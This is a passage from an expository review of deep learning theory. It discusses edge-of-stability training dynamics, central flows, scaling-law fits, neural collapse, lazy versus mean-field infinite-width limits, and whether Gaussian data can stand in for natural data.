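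| Frozen kernel | No change in internal representations | Error set by alignment of target and kernel; early error independent of data set size | Test errors of ReLU networks of width 500; error curves of a ResNet-18 |
| Single- and multi-index models | Gaussian inputs, few relevant directions | Fewer examples than a fixed kernel needs | Proofs for nonlinear networks, on the same kind of data |
| Quadratic network | Squares as the only nonlinear function, Gaussian inputs, quadratic target | Width acts like weight decay | Trained quadratic networks only |
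| Single-head attention | Equal queries and keys, one layer, Gaussian tokens | Many singular values at zero, a few standing apart from the rest | Similar patterns in the weights of trained transformers |

The evidence is strongest for the frozen kernel because it is the only model here whose numerical predictions for test error agreed with measurements on ordinary networks. The comparison with transformers is weaker evidence. Boncoraglio and colleagues call the agreement qualitative, and other models might produce a spectrum with the same general shape.

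The best-supported effect is that networks learn the parts of a task in order of strength, strongest first. The linear network does this as training proceeds, and kernel regression does it as the number of examples grows. Boncoraglio and colleagues find the same effect in attention when the target's strengths follow a power law, and learning the modes one after another then produces a power law in the test error. Troiani, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks*, report sequential learning in a solvable model of deep attention and in a more realistic setting. These models leave out different things, so no single omission is likely to explain the effect, but most of them assume Gaussian or whitened inputs.

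These results are hard to combine. The linear network learns features but can represent only linear functions, while the frozen kernel can learn nonlinear functions without learning any features. Simon, Kunin and colleagues say that each of the newer nonlinear models captures only part of the full behaviour and that no unified framework has emerged. Anyone applying these results to a new network must therefore guess which model resembles it, then measure the network to check.

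## The case for measuring regularities first

In what Simon and colleagues call "top-down" theory, one finds a regularity by measurement and then looks for the reasons. They cite the laws of Kepler, Boyle, Hooke, Ohm and Faraday as precedents. Kepler worked out from astronomical records that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its distance from the sun. He published the rule in 1619, and Newton derived it from his law of gravitation in 1687. Boyle found by experiment that the pressure of a gas at a fixed temperature is inversely proportional to its volume, long before anyone derived this from the motion of molecules.

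Neural networks suit measuring regularities first because they are easy to measure and rerun, but it is hard to know what to measure. According to Simon and colleagues, the quantities that follow laws are usually aggregates over many weights or examples. They warn that most aggregates follow no simple law, or seem not to until somebody plots them against the right variable. The largest curvature of the loss is one quantity that does follow a simple law.

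### The edge of stability

At any setting of the weights, the loss curves more strongly in some directions than in others. The sharpness is the curvature in the direction where it is greatest (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the table of second derivatives). Suppose that the loss along this direction is L = ½sx², where x is the distance from the bottom and s is the sharpness. The gradient is sx, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to

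x − ηsx = (1 − ηs)x.

If s is between 0 and 2/η, the factor 1 − ηs lies between −1 and 1, and x shrinks. If s is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, so x changes sign and grows at every step. With η = 0.02, the limit on s is 100. At a sharpness of 90, each step multiplies x by −0.8. At 105, each step multiplies x by −1.1, and the distance grows 117-fold after 50 steps.

Traditional analyses of gradient descent assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness during full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses the whole training set. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a very small learning rate, the sharpness rose for almost the entire run, a tendency they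 named progressive sharpening. With a learning rate of 0.01, it rose to the limit of 200, and the weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic loss. About 215 steps later, the loss jumped. On a quadratic, the run would have diverged, but here the loss resumed falling, unevenly, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. They called this regime the edge of stability.

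They also checked whether the plateau moves with the limit. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 mid-run, the sharpness immediately started rising and stopped near 300. Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, raises the limit on a quadratic to (2 + 2β)/η, and in runs with momentum the sharpness levelled off at this new value. The plateau also appeared in eleven kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10 images and in a transformer trained on text.

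Engineers could choose a learning rate low enough to keep the sharpness below the limit, but training would be extremely slow. The sharpness of a VGG network, a standard image classifier, rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 under gradient flow. Training it while staying below the limit would have taken at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

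The law holds only for full-batch training. When each step uses a small random batch, as is usual in practice, the sharpness does not always settle, and nobody can calculate its level from the learning rate alone.

### Self-stabilisation

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues did not know why training at the edge of stability fails to diverge. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the reason in the third-order term of the loss, which traditional analyses leave out. A loss with two weights, x and s, is enough to show the mechanism:

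L = ½sx² − as.

The curvature in the x direction is now itself a weight, s, and the constant a is positive, so the loss falls as s rises. This stands in for progressive sharpening. A step of gradient descent changes the weights as follows:

x → (1 − ηs)x and s → s + η(a − ½x²).

With η = 0.02 and a = 2, s rises while x is within 2 of zero. When s passes 100, x starts to swing with growing amplitude. Once the swings exceed 2, the bracket turns negative and s falls. When s drops below 100, the swings shrink and the cycle begins again. The swings thus reduce the sharpness that causes them. Damian and colleagues call this self-stabilisation and show that a change of variables turns the equations into the predator–prey model of ecology.

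The same thing happens with other smooth losses. If the weights are displaced by x along the sharpest direction, the third-order term adds ½x²∇S to the gradient, which points in the direction that increases the sharpness S fastest. Each step moves against the gradient, so this term lowers the sharpness a little, by an amount that grows as x².

Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent then stays close to a path that lowers the loss while keeping S at or below 2/η. The proof covers a limited number of steps and assumes that the loss keeps pushing the sharpness up, that only one direction has reached the limit, and that terms beyond the third order are small. Their predictions agreed well with training runs of a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small transformer. In some other runs, especially with logistic loss, the fourth-order terms were too large, so the researchers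 had to use a more general set of equations.

### Central flows

In most runs, several directions reach the limit, and the swings along them interact, often chaotically. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) calculated the path around which the weights swing instead of trying to predict each swing.

To do this they averaged the training equation over short stretches of time. With a single direction at the limit, the average of x is zero, but the average of x² is some positive number σ². The average gradient is therefore ∇L + ½σ²∇S, and the averaged weights w follow

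dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

It remains to find σ². Since experiments show the sharpness staying near 2/η, they chose the only value that keeps it exactly there:

σ² = −2(∇L · ∇S) / ‖∇S‖².

In the two-weight example this gives σ² = 2a = 4, or swings of 2 in either direction. When several directions are at the limit, a covariance matrix replaces σ², and similar conditions determine it. When none is at the limit, the equation reduces to gradient flow. Cohen, Damian and colleagues call the equation's solution the central flow.

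The central flow predicts the path of the weights, the size of the swings and the training loss. The swings raise the average loss by σ²/η. The loss along the central flow itself provably never rises, so within the theory the swings cause the ups and downs of the measured loss. The equation also separates two effects of the learning rate. Doubling the learning rate makes the weights move along their path twice as fast, but it also halves the permitted sharpness, which changes the path.

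They tested the theory on six architectures, including a ResNet, a vision transformer and a language-style transformer, using either part of CIFAR-10 or an artificial sorting task. The weights generally stayed close to the central flow, whereas gradient flow drifted away from them once the sharpness reached 2/η. In the vision transformer, the predicted variances followed the measured ones even when the curvature had reached 2/η in three directions, and the predicted loss closely matched the smoothed loss of the real run. The agreement gets worse at large learning rates, after large spikes and in networks with ReLUs, and it is often worse with cross-entropy loss than with squared error. The theory covers gradient descent and some adaptive optimisers, but not random batches or momentum. Calculating the flow also takes so much computation that they could test it only on small networks.

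The central flow is only partly derived from first principles. The averaged equation follows from the training rule by a stated approximation, but the condition that fixes σ² comes from measurement. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) reduces this reliance on measurement by identifying a regime in which the central flow is the formal limit of gradient descent.

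Other theorists have restored some of the detail that averaging removes. *Edge Flow* (2026) uses a separate equation for the size of the swings, so its model reproduces how the sharpness overshoots 2/η and then settles, whereas the central flow holds it at exactly 2/η. Both models matched gradient descent closely on a convolutional network. *Rod Flow* (2026) gives a two-weight loss on which a third model follows gradient descent precisely and the central flow does not.

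### Why sharpness rises, and whether it affects test error

These theories explain why the sharpness stops at 2/η but assume that it rises. A linear network with one weight b in its first layer and one weight c in its second shows part of the reason it rises. The network has to learn the product bc = 4, with loss ½(4 − bc)². If both weights start at 0.1, the sharpness under gradient flow starts at about 4, dips to 2 and ends at 8. At any solution, the sharpness equals b² + c². The weights have to grow to fit the target, and the larger one weight is, the more the output changes when the other changes. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) also connects sharpness with the size of the weights in larger networks.

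Progressive sharpening has been proved for deep linear networks, and *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves it for a tiny nonlinear network with particular starting weights and learning rates. Progressive sharpening may have several causes. In the solvable model of *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026), sharpness tends to rise if the starting weights are small and to fall if they are large. Uneven noise in the labels can also make it rise, but only when training uses random batches.

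Any general explanation of progressive sharpening will have to account for how much the sharpness rises under different conditions. *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reports that it rises more with larger training sets, deeper networks and larger batches. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that it rises less in wider networks. It does not rise at all in the infinite-width limit with a frozen kernel, so the frozen-kernel model can't explain the rise. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) describes progressive sharpening as closely tied to feature learning.

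The connection with test error is weaker still, and Cohen, Kaur and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim one. Damian and colleagues cite earlier work in which lower sharpness and higher learning rates accompanied better generalisation. In one standard setting, they also found that full-batch gradient descent generalised better with larger learning rates. This suggests a link, because a larger learning rate forces the sharpness down, but changing the learning rate also changes the speed of training.

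Sharpness alone cannot determine test error. In the small linear network, b = 8 and c = 0.5 give the same product as b = c = 2. The two networks make the same prediction on every input, so they have the same test error, but their sharpness is 64.25 and 8 respectively. To explain generalisation by sharpness, a theorist would have to show that the functions gradient descent can reach at low sharpness are the ones that suit natural data. Cohen, Damian and colleagues acknowledge that their theory describes a penalty on sharpness but does not show how that penalty affects what the network learns.

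### Scaling laws

Neural scaling laws are in the opposite position, because they concern test loss directly but have no agreed derivation. To measure one, researchers train networks of the same architecture in many sizes and on different amounts of data, and record the test loss at the end of each run. Simon and colleagues trace the approach to work by Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and Kaplan and colleagues in 2020. Within one family of architectures, the final loss depends predictably on the number of weights, the amount of data and the computation used. When data and computation are not the bottleneck, the loss for N weights is roughly

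L = A/N^α,

which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. If α is 0.1, a network with ten times as many weights has a loss about 21% lower.

The curves are smooth, but the numbers researchers extract from them depend on the formula they fit. Text is partly unpredictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero, and many researchers add a constant floor to the formula. Suppose that networks with 1, 10 and 100 million weights have losses of 4.00, 3.18 and 2.52. With N in millions, the formula 4/N^0.1 fits all three. The formula 1 + 3/N^0.147, which has a floor of 1, fits the outer two and misses the middle one by about 1%, which could easily pass for noise. Although the data hardly distinguish the two formulas, the second exponent is almost 50% larger, and the formulas predict losses of 1.59 and 1.77 at 10 billion weights.

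Differences between fits have affected practice. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 fits implied that most of a larger computing budget should go into a larger network, but Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that training data should grow in proportion to the number of weights.

The exponents may also depend on the architecture and the optimiser, not only on structure in the data, to which many theorists attribute them. Simon and colleagues cite two papers from 2026 as evidence. If so, an exponent measured for one kind of network and training method may not hold for another, and a theory that derives exponents purely from data would be incomplete.

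### Neural collapse

Some regularities concern a network's internal representations. One is neural collapse, which Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. They examined the last hidden layer of image classifiers at the end of training. This layer represents each image as a list of numbers. The representations of training images from the same class clustered tightly around their average, and the class averages were all equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle for three classes or a regular tetrahedron for four.

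An idealised model explains the regular arrangement of the representations. The model keeps only the last layer and treats the representation of each training image as a set of free variables, as if training could put it anywhere. The loss is cross-entropy plus a small penalty on large weights and representations. Replacing all the representations in a class with their average lowers the penalty and never raises the cross-entropy, because cross-entropy is convex in the representations. Each class therefore shrinks to a point. Spreading the points out evenly then gives the best separation for a given penalty. According to Simon and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues showed in 2021 that this arrangement minimises the loss in this model.

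The model is a reasonable idealisation of a network that can fit almost anything, but it contains no images. It gives the same arrangement whether the labels are true or random, so it explains the geometry of the training set but not why the network works on new data.

### Does a fitted law explain anything?

One may object that fitting a curve to measurements only describes them. A power law that predicts the loss of the next network does not show why the loss falls or when the law will stop holding, just as Kepler's law did not show why planets orbit the sun.

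A measured law limits which explanations can be right. For example, a planet on a circular orbit with radius r and period T has an acceleration of 4π²r/T². If gravity weakened with distance as 1/r^p, then T² would be proportional to r^(p+1). Kepler had found that T² is proportional to r³, so p must be 2, which rules out an inverse-cube law, for instance.

Measurements of the edge of stability similarly constrained theory. Before 2021, a theorist could explain why gradient descent works by assuming that the sharpness stays below 2/η, where η is the learning rate. The measurements showed that the sharpness instead rises to about 2/η and hovers there. Later theories therefore had to explain that value, as self-stabilisation does.

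Scaling laws have so far been a less demanding test. Theorists have derived power laws from the dimension of the data, from the way networks pack many features into few neurons, and from power laws already present in the task. All of these derivations produce the right kind of curve, so researchers can distinguish them only by the exponent, and the fitted exponent can change by almost half depending on the minimum loss the researcher assumes.

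## Does an infinitely wide network, once corrected, describe a real one?

In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved that a network with infinitely many neurons in each layer, under a common scaling of its weights, is exactly equivalent to a kernel method whose kernel stays fixed during training. Real networks are a few hundred to about ten thousand neurons wide, and researchers soon disagreed about how much the difference matters. Mikhail Belkin told Communications of the ACM that the proof had made him more committed to kernels, and that kernels might already represent the interesting things about neural networks. Boaz Barak objected that networks, unlike kernels, learn their features from the data, so any explanation of networks' success has to go beyond kernels. Andrea Montanari suspected a mixture of both, and said it is easy to find tasks on which networks work well and no kernel method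 does. Belkin responded that such examples show what networks can compute, which may not be what they compute in practice.

The dispute has since become more complicated, because there is another way to make a network infinitely wide that lets its features change during training. Someone can therefore believe that a real network is an infinite network plus small corrections and still disagree with Belkin about which infinite network to correct.

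### Two ways to take the width to infinity

Consider a network with one hidden layer of n neurons,

f(x) = (α/n) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x),

where φ is a nonlinear function, the weights start at random with a typical size of 1, and α is a fixed output multiplier. Suppose that training has to change the output by about 1. As in the µP calculation, the changes to the n terms add up. If each weight moves by δ, the output changes by about (α/n) × n × δ = αδ, so δ has to be about 1/α.

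The usual scaling divides the sum by √n, which corresponds to α = √n. Each weight then moves by about 1/√n, or 0.01 at a width of 10,000. In this lazy regime, the hidden neurons respond to every input almost as they did before training, but their small changes add up to a different output. Dividing by n instead gives α = 1 and produces the rich regime, in which each weight has to move by about its own starting size, however wide the network is. Simon and colleagues compare the two regimes to metal, which springs back after a small force but changes its internal structure under a large one.

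The small linear network used earlier, with one training example and output (α/n) Σ aᵢbᵢ, gives an exact version of this estimate. If one adjusts the learning rate so that the kernel K again starts at 2, and the output starts at 0 and has to reach y, the same calculation as before shows that training ends at

K = 2√(1 + y²/α²).

The width matters only through α. For y = 1, the kernel's final value is 2.83 when α is 1 (as found earlier), 2.001 when α is 30, and 20.1 when α is 0.1.

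In 2019 Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues, who coined the word "lazy" for this regime, showed the effect in a nonlinear network, and Simon and colleagues later reran the experiment. A fixed teacher network with three ReLU neurons labels two-dimensional inputs, and a student with 200 ReLU neurons trains to match it. With an output multiplier of 30, the loss fell although the student's weights hardly moved. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew substantially and turned until they clustered around the directions of the teacher's three neurons. The usual scaling corresponds to a multiplier of √200, or about 14, so a multiplier of 30 makes this student lazier than usual. The student had 200 neurons in both runs, so laziness comes from the scale of the output and can occur at any width, becoming exact as the width goes to infinity.

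When α stays at 1 and n grows, the output becomes an average over very many neurons. Theorists can then track the distribution of the neurons' weights, which changes during training, instead of each neuron. They call this the mean-field limit, after a method in physics that replaces the interactions among many particles with an average field. Several groups worked it out for a single hidden layer around 2018, and others later extended it to deep networks. The µP scaling rules have the same limit.

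Vaintrob (2026), in *generalization and infinite width*, proposes a way that a theory of averages could describe neurons that work together. Each neuron is imagined to have a job, and the weight between two neurons is drawn at random from a distribution that depends on their two jobs. If a network has learned a logical circuit, for example, each job corresponds to a gate in the circuit, and a great many neurons implement each gate. Neurons are then independent given their jobs, but the jobs can depend on one another in ways as complicated as the circuit.

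### Real networks against their frozen kernels

Microsoft's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* reports that the best frozen-kernel models do worse than ordinary finite-width networks. Such a gap is hard to interpret. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) say that earlier head-to-head comparisons, including those by Arora and colleagues in 2019 and Lee and colleagues in 2020, gave mixed results. They point out that the winner can change with the size of the data set or the training settings, and that whether a kernel captures "most" of a network's performance is subjective. They therefore compared how quickly test error falls as the training set grows.

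Their main task was to tell dogs from horses in small artificial photographs, which a generative model had produced in the style of CIFAR-10. This gave them enough images to measure a whole learning curve. They trained a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer, the frozen kernel of that same network at its starting weights, and the frozen kernel of an infinitely wide version. All three used the usual scaling and the same optimiser, so they would have behaved identically at infinite width. In each case the test error fell roughly as n^(−β), where n is here the number of training images:

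| Model | β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen kernel, 64 channels | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| Frozen kernel, infinite width | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Trained network, 64 channels | 0.307 | 10 times as much |

The network kept its advantage when the number of channels, the learning rate or the batch size changed. Its exponent was 0.276 with 16 channels and 0.279 with 1,024. Tripling the learning rate gave an exponent of 0.333, and cutting it to a tenth gave 0.262. Full-batch training gave 0.294.

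Differences in exponent are easy to miss on small data sets. If the network and the infinite-width kernel had the same error at 1,000 images, these exponents would make the kernel's error about 1.9 times the network's at a million. This may partly explain why earlier comparisons disagreed, and why the kernel formula could predict the test errors of some networks 500 neurons wide.

Under the chosen scaling, the network was bound to turn into the kernel once it was wide enough. With 4,000 training images, the network's error first fell as it got wider, then began to rise towards the kernel's. The rise was clearer in another task, deciding whether a house number's digit is odd or even, where a training set of 1,000 images made it possible to test networks with up to 4,096 channels. This means that the usual scaling gradually removes feature learning as the width grows, not that wide networks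 are bad. Under µP, wider networks usually do better.

Part of the kernel picture still holds. If one takes the kernel from a network at the end of training and uses it for regression on the same data, the learning curve is very close to the network's own. Barak had suggested in Communications of the ACM that there may be a right kernel for the data, and that neural networks happen to be good at learning it. The 2022 experiments fit this idea, except that the learned kernel kept improving as the training set that produced it grew from 500 images to about a million. When the kernel of a network trained on 16,000 images was frozen and fitted to data sets of different sizes, the learning curve's exponent was only 0.103. Theorists still have to explain how training on more data produces a better kernel.

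The learned kernel also keeps changing throughout training. Fort and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that it changes quickly in the first few passes through the data and slowly after that. If so, one could train a network briefly and then treat its kernel as fixed. Vyas and colleagues saw no such slowdown when they plotted the kernel's test error against training time on logarithmic axes. After the first 140 batches, about half a pass through the data, the error fell along a roughly straight line until the network had almost fitted its training set.

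The frozen kernel did describe those first 140 batches well. It may also describe fine-tuning, in which engineers train an existing language model a little further on a new task. Simon and colleagues cite Malladi and colleagues (2023) and Ren and Sutherland (2025) as evidence that fine-tuning is nearly linear in the weights. This is plausible, because pre-training has already produced useful features and the weights may not need to move far. However, the kernel for fine-tuning comes from a trained network, so its success would not support the kernel of a random network or explain the generalisation that comes from pre-training.

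Jacot himself accepted in Communications of the ACM that networks are not always close to kernel methods, but he defended the kernel as a way to compare architectures. A convolutional network is insensitive to where an object appears in a picture, and its kernel inherits this property before any training. Building such features into a kernel greatly improves its performance. The frozen kernel can therefore explain the part of a network's inductive bias that comes from its architecture.

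### Do feature-learning networks of different widths agree?

If the mean-field limit is the right idealisation, widening a network under µP should eventually stop changing what it does. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested this by training networks of many widths and comparing them throughout training. They mostly used each training example only once, or with heavy random alterations, so that memorisation would not affect the comparison. Because they could not train an infinitely wide network, they used the widest one in its place.

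The width at which the loss curves came together depended on the task:

| Task | Training | Width needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-5m (small artificial photographs) | one pass through 5 million images | 128 |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) | four passes | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | one pass | about 4,000 |

All of these widths are within the range that engineers use. GPT-3 has a width of up to 12,288. Besides agreeing on average loss, wide networks gave nearly the same output on individual test images and words, and their hidden neurons had nearly the same distribution of inputs. In transformers, the attention matrices also looked alike. On CIFAR-5m, the sharpness rose in the same way at different widths. The frozen kernel can't reproduce that rise, which is a good reason to prefer the mean-field limit.

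On the harder tasks, narrow networks followed the wide ones early in training and then fell behind, and the narrower the network, the sooner this happened. Vyas and colleagues separated two causes. The first is variance, which is inversely proportional to width and arises because a narrow network depends more on its random starting weights. Averaging the outputs of many networks removes this variance, but an average of many narrow networks was still worse than a single wide one. Narrowness therefore also shifts the typical function that training produces. This second cause, which they call bias, was the larger effect on the hard tasks.

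They traced the bias to the modes of the kernel. In a small network learning a quadratic polynomial, close to the lazy regime, width hardly affected the kernel's eigenvalues but did change its eigenfunctions. In narrower networks, more of the target fell into modes with small eigenvalues, which take longer to learn. The kernels of residual networks trained on CIFAR-5m showed the same pattern.

### Can corrections rescue the frozen kernel?

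Roberts and Yaida's expansion starts from the frozen kernel and restores feature learning through corrections in powers of 1/n, where n is the width. In a comment under *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Dmitry Vaintrob argued that even with higher-order corrections, the frozen kernel keeps most of its poor generalisation, because the expansion is always around a trivial solution. Mean-field theory instead expands around nontrivial solutions.

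The comment doesn't include a proof, but the small linear network shows how corrections can fail. If we write x for y²/α², the final kernel is

K = 2√(1 + x) = 2(1 + x/2 − x²/8 + x³/16 − …).

The leading 2 is the frozen kernel, and each further term is a correction. With y = 1, the corrected values are as follows:

| α | Exact K | No correction | One | Two | Three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
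| 10 (usual scaling, width 100) | 2.010 | 2 | 2.010 | 2.010 | 2.010 |
| 1 (mean-field scaling) | 2.83 | 2 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.88 |
| 0.1 | 20.1 | 2 | 102 | −2,398 | 122,602 |

The corrections are accurate when the kernel changes little. When the kernel has to change by a large factor, every additional term makes the answer worse. The exact solution is still well behaved at α = 0.1, but it is too far from the frozen kernel for the series to converge to it.

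The first row of the table is also the best defence of the expansion. Under the usual scaling x is only 1/n, and at the widths people use, a single correction gives almost the exact kernel. Roberts and Yaida can fairly say that they expand around the right limit for that scaling. But the toy network has only one training example. In 2022 Vyas and colleagues judged that, for networks with many examples, such expansions need much larger widths than people use in practice. The truncated theories let the kernel change but hold constant the higher-order quantities that drive the change. In the experiments those quantities also changed significantly, and a model that used their starting values did not match the trained network. This agrees with Vaintrob's claim, although Vyas and colleagues conclude only that such theories "may" be insufficient.

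The standard expansion around the mean-field limit predicts that the extra loss from a finite width n shrinks as 1/n on every task. Vyas and colleagues in 2023 fitted losses late in training on ImageNet and Wikitext-103 with a power of the width plus a constant. The fits were excellent, but the exponents differed between the tasks and were significantly different from 1. They took the good fits as evidence that the networks do approach a limit, but thought the exponents suggested that nobody yet has the right theory of how they approach it. The mean-field limit is therefore the better starting point, but "infinite width plus a small correction" still does not adequately describe a real network late in training on a hard task.

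### What an infinitely wide network can learn

Vaintrob's argument was more about generalisation than the size of the kernel, and there is now a theorem about generalisation. Vaintrob and Hänni (2026), in *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, consider targets that assign a number to each string of d bits. They ask which of these targets a network can learn from a number of examples that grows no faster than some fixed power of d. Under lazy scaling, an infinitely wide network cannot learn parities from that few examples, even though quite small networks can compute them.

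Vaintrob and Hänni measure the difficulty of a target by how unlikely a random network is to compute it. For a network of width N with all its weights drawn from the starting distribution, under mean-field scaling, the probability that the average squared error over all strings is at most ε behaves like e^(−Ns), where s depends on the target and on ε. This is the success rate of guess and check when the training set contains every possible input. They call s the reduced entropy. It is finite for every target, because a network can memorise all 2ᵈ strings, but it is very large for most targets.

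Their theorem says that the following conditions are equivalent, for networks of a fixed depth and up to some slack in the error:

- an infinitely wide network can learn the target from polynomially many examples;
- a network of polynomial width can learn it from polynomially many examples;
- some network of polynomial width computes it with a small error;
- its reduced entropy is polynomial in d.

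One half of the proof turns a small network into a wide one by cloning its neurons. Vaintrob's post explains the idea for an even richer scaling, where it is simplest. Suppose a neuron passes its output z to another through a weight of 3. If we replace each neuron with ten copies, and the one weight with a hundred weights of 0.3, each copy in the next layer receives 10 × 0.3z = 3z, as before, so the wide network computes the same function. The sum of the squared weights also stays the same, at 100 × 0.09 = 9, so a starting distribution that favours small weights doesn't penalise the network for being wide. At the mean-field scaling the copies also have to vary randomly, which makes the proof harder.

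The other half shrinks an infinite network to a small one, and generalisation depends on this step. Selecting the good networks from the random ones takes Ns nats of information. In a PAC-Bayes bound, this amount has to be small compared with the number of examples, which is impossible if N is infinite. Vaintrob and Hänni avoid this by choosing a polynomial number of neurons from the infinite network. They keep what these neurons do in the few directions that the data have shaped, and replace the rest with fresh random noise. The resulting small network agrees closely with the infinite one on every input at once. The infinite network therefore generalises because it computes almost the same function as a small one.

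This makes the mean-field limit a much better idealisation of learning than the frozen kernel, at least for the Bayesian learner that the theorem covers. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that gradient descent finds the same solutions. "Polynomial" is also too coarse a measure to distinguish a thousand examples from a billion, so the theorem does not predict any particular network's test error. The bounds weaken so quickly with depth that Vaintrob considers them of only theoretical interest for deep networks, though he hopes to improve them.

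He also admits that the networks people train are not close to the infinite-width limit. He hopes that a large network consists of many simple circuits, and that the width is effectively infinite for each of them. The circuits would have to share a limited total weight, which could push each of them towards the rich regime even when the network as a whole has the usual scaling. He presents this as a conjecture. He notes that it would fail for some circuits in real networks that rely on only one or a few neurons, because a theory of large populations needs many neurons to average over.

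### The Discretization Hypothesis

Engineers can't exactly solve the equations for air flow over a wing, so they divide space and time into small cells and compute an approximate solution, which becomes more accurate as the cells shrink. Simon and colleagues say that many theorists think of neural networks similarly, as noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large networks, with width and depth in place of space and time. They call this belief the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it.

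The analogy is closest for depth. In a residual network, each of L layers can add 1/L times some function of its input to that input, which is the same as Euler's method for solving a differential equation in L steps. For example, the equation dz/dt = z, starting from z = 1 at t = 0, has the exact solution e ≈ 2.718 at t = 1. Ten steps give 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.594 and a hundred give 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.705, so taking ten times as many steps cuts the error to about a tenth. *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) proves that residual networks have a depth error of this kind during training. It also proves that increasing depth alone brings the network to its mean-field limit, whatever the hidden width. Earlier results required the hidden layers to become very wide, whereas in practice the hidden width is usually comparable to the width of the signal that passes between the layers. If the new result carries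 over to the architectures in practical use, a very deep network could be close to an infinite-width limit without being especially wide.

According to Simon and colleagues, the hypothesis implies that finite size typically makes performance worse, and that its benefit is saving data, time, memory and computation. To falsify the hypothesis, one would have to show that finite size brings a general benefit that nothing else can provide.

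In the 2022 learning-curve experiments, networks of moderate width beat the infinitely wide kernel because they learned features, which an infinitely wide network can also do if one divides its output by n instead of √n. The 2023 experiments are a better candidate for a benefit of finite width itself. When Vyas and colleagues gave half of 50,000 training images noisy labels and trained for many passes, some averages of narrower networks beat averages of wider ones. This was a single, deliberately difficult data set, so the result does not establish a general benefit. Wide networks may also be able to get this benefit in other ways. In the solvable quadratic networks described earlier, a wide network with well-chosen weight decay did about as well as a narrow one.

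The phrase "in any other way" makes the hypothesis hard to refute. Whenever a finite network does better than an infinite one, a defender can look for a different limit, penalty or stopping time that removes the difference. The move from the lazy limit to the mean-field limit was a legitimate change of this kind, because the mean-field limit then yielded testable predictions about ordinary networks. A change that fitted only the case that prompted it would be worth much less.

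The hypothesis also has to specify which quantities grow, and how fast. For example, if n is the width and m is the number of training examples, the fraction n/(n + m) tends to 1 if n goes to infinity first, to 0 if m does, and to a value in between if both grow in a fixed ratio. Simon and colleagues point out that a network with infinitely many weights and a fixed data set can fit the data perfectly, so that limit can't show how the loss depends on the size of the model. A theory of scaling laws probably has to let the data and the network grow together. Vyas and colleagues also caution that they held the training time fixed while they increased the width. The largest language models are wider than their predecessors but also train for longer, and longer training made networks of different widths behave less alike.

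## Can simplified data stand in for natural data?

Taking the width to infinity simplifies the network. Most theories also simplify the data, typically by replacing images or text with random Gaussian vectors. Theorists can choose how to simplify the data, but they must assume something about it.

### Why a derivation needs a premise about the data

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Simon and colleagues credit to a 1996 paper by David Wolpert, states that all learners have the same average accuracy on unseen inputs when the average is taken over all possible targets. For example, suppose a learner has to label each of the eight strings of three bits with 0 or 1, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings. The learner sees the labels of six strings and predicts the other two. Exactly four labellings agree with what it has seen, one for each way of labelling the remaining two strings. Whatever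 the learner predicts, one of the four makes both predictions right, two make one prediction right, and one makes both wrong. The average score is therefore 50% for any learner, whether it uses a neural network or tosses a coin.

This average gives every labelling equal weight, and for a large set of inputs almost all labellings look like noise. Natural tasks are a tiny, unusual subset of these labellings, so success on natural data is consistent with the theorem. However, any proof of success needs a premise that excludes most labellings or gives them little weight. In the fruit network, this was the premise that apples and pears cost the same. Description-length bounds guarantee a low test error only if a compressible network fits the training set. Whether one does depends on the data, so these bounds also need a premise about the data, even though they seem not to.

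Simon and colleagues list some properties that many natural data sets share. Images and audio signals tend to have power-law spectra, sparse structure and patterns at many scales. Word frequencies in many natural and artificial languages follow Zipf's law, under which the frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k. The simplest premise keeps only the means and covariances of the data and leaves out most of this structure.

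### When means and covariances are enough

The mean and covariance fully determine a Gaussian distribution. Gaussian universality is the claim that replacing real data with Gaussian data of the same mean and covariance leaves the test error almost unchanged.

Linear regression shows why this can be true. If the correct weights are w* and training produces w, the error on an input x is (w − w*)·x. The average of its square is

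(w − w*)ᵀ Σ (w − w*),

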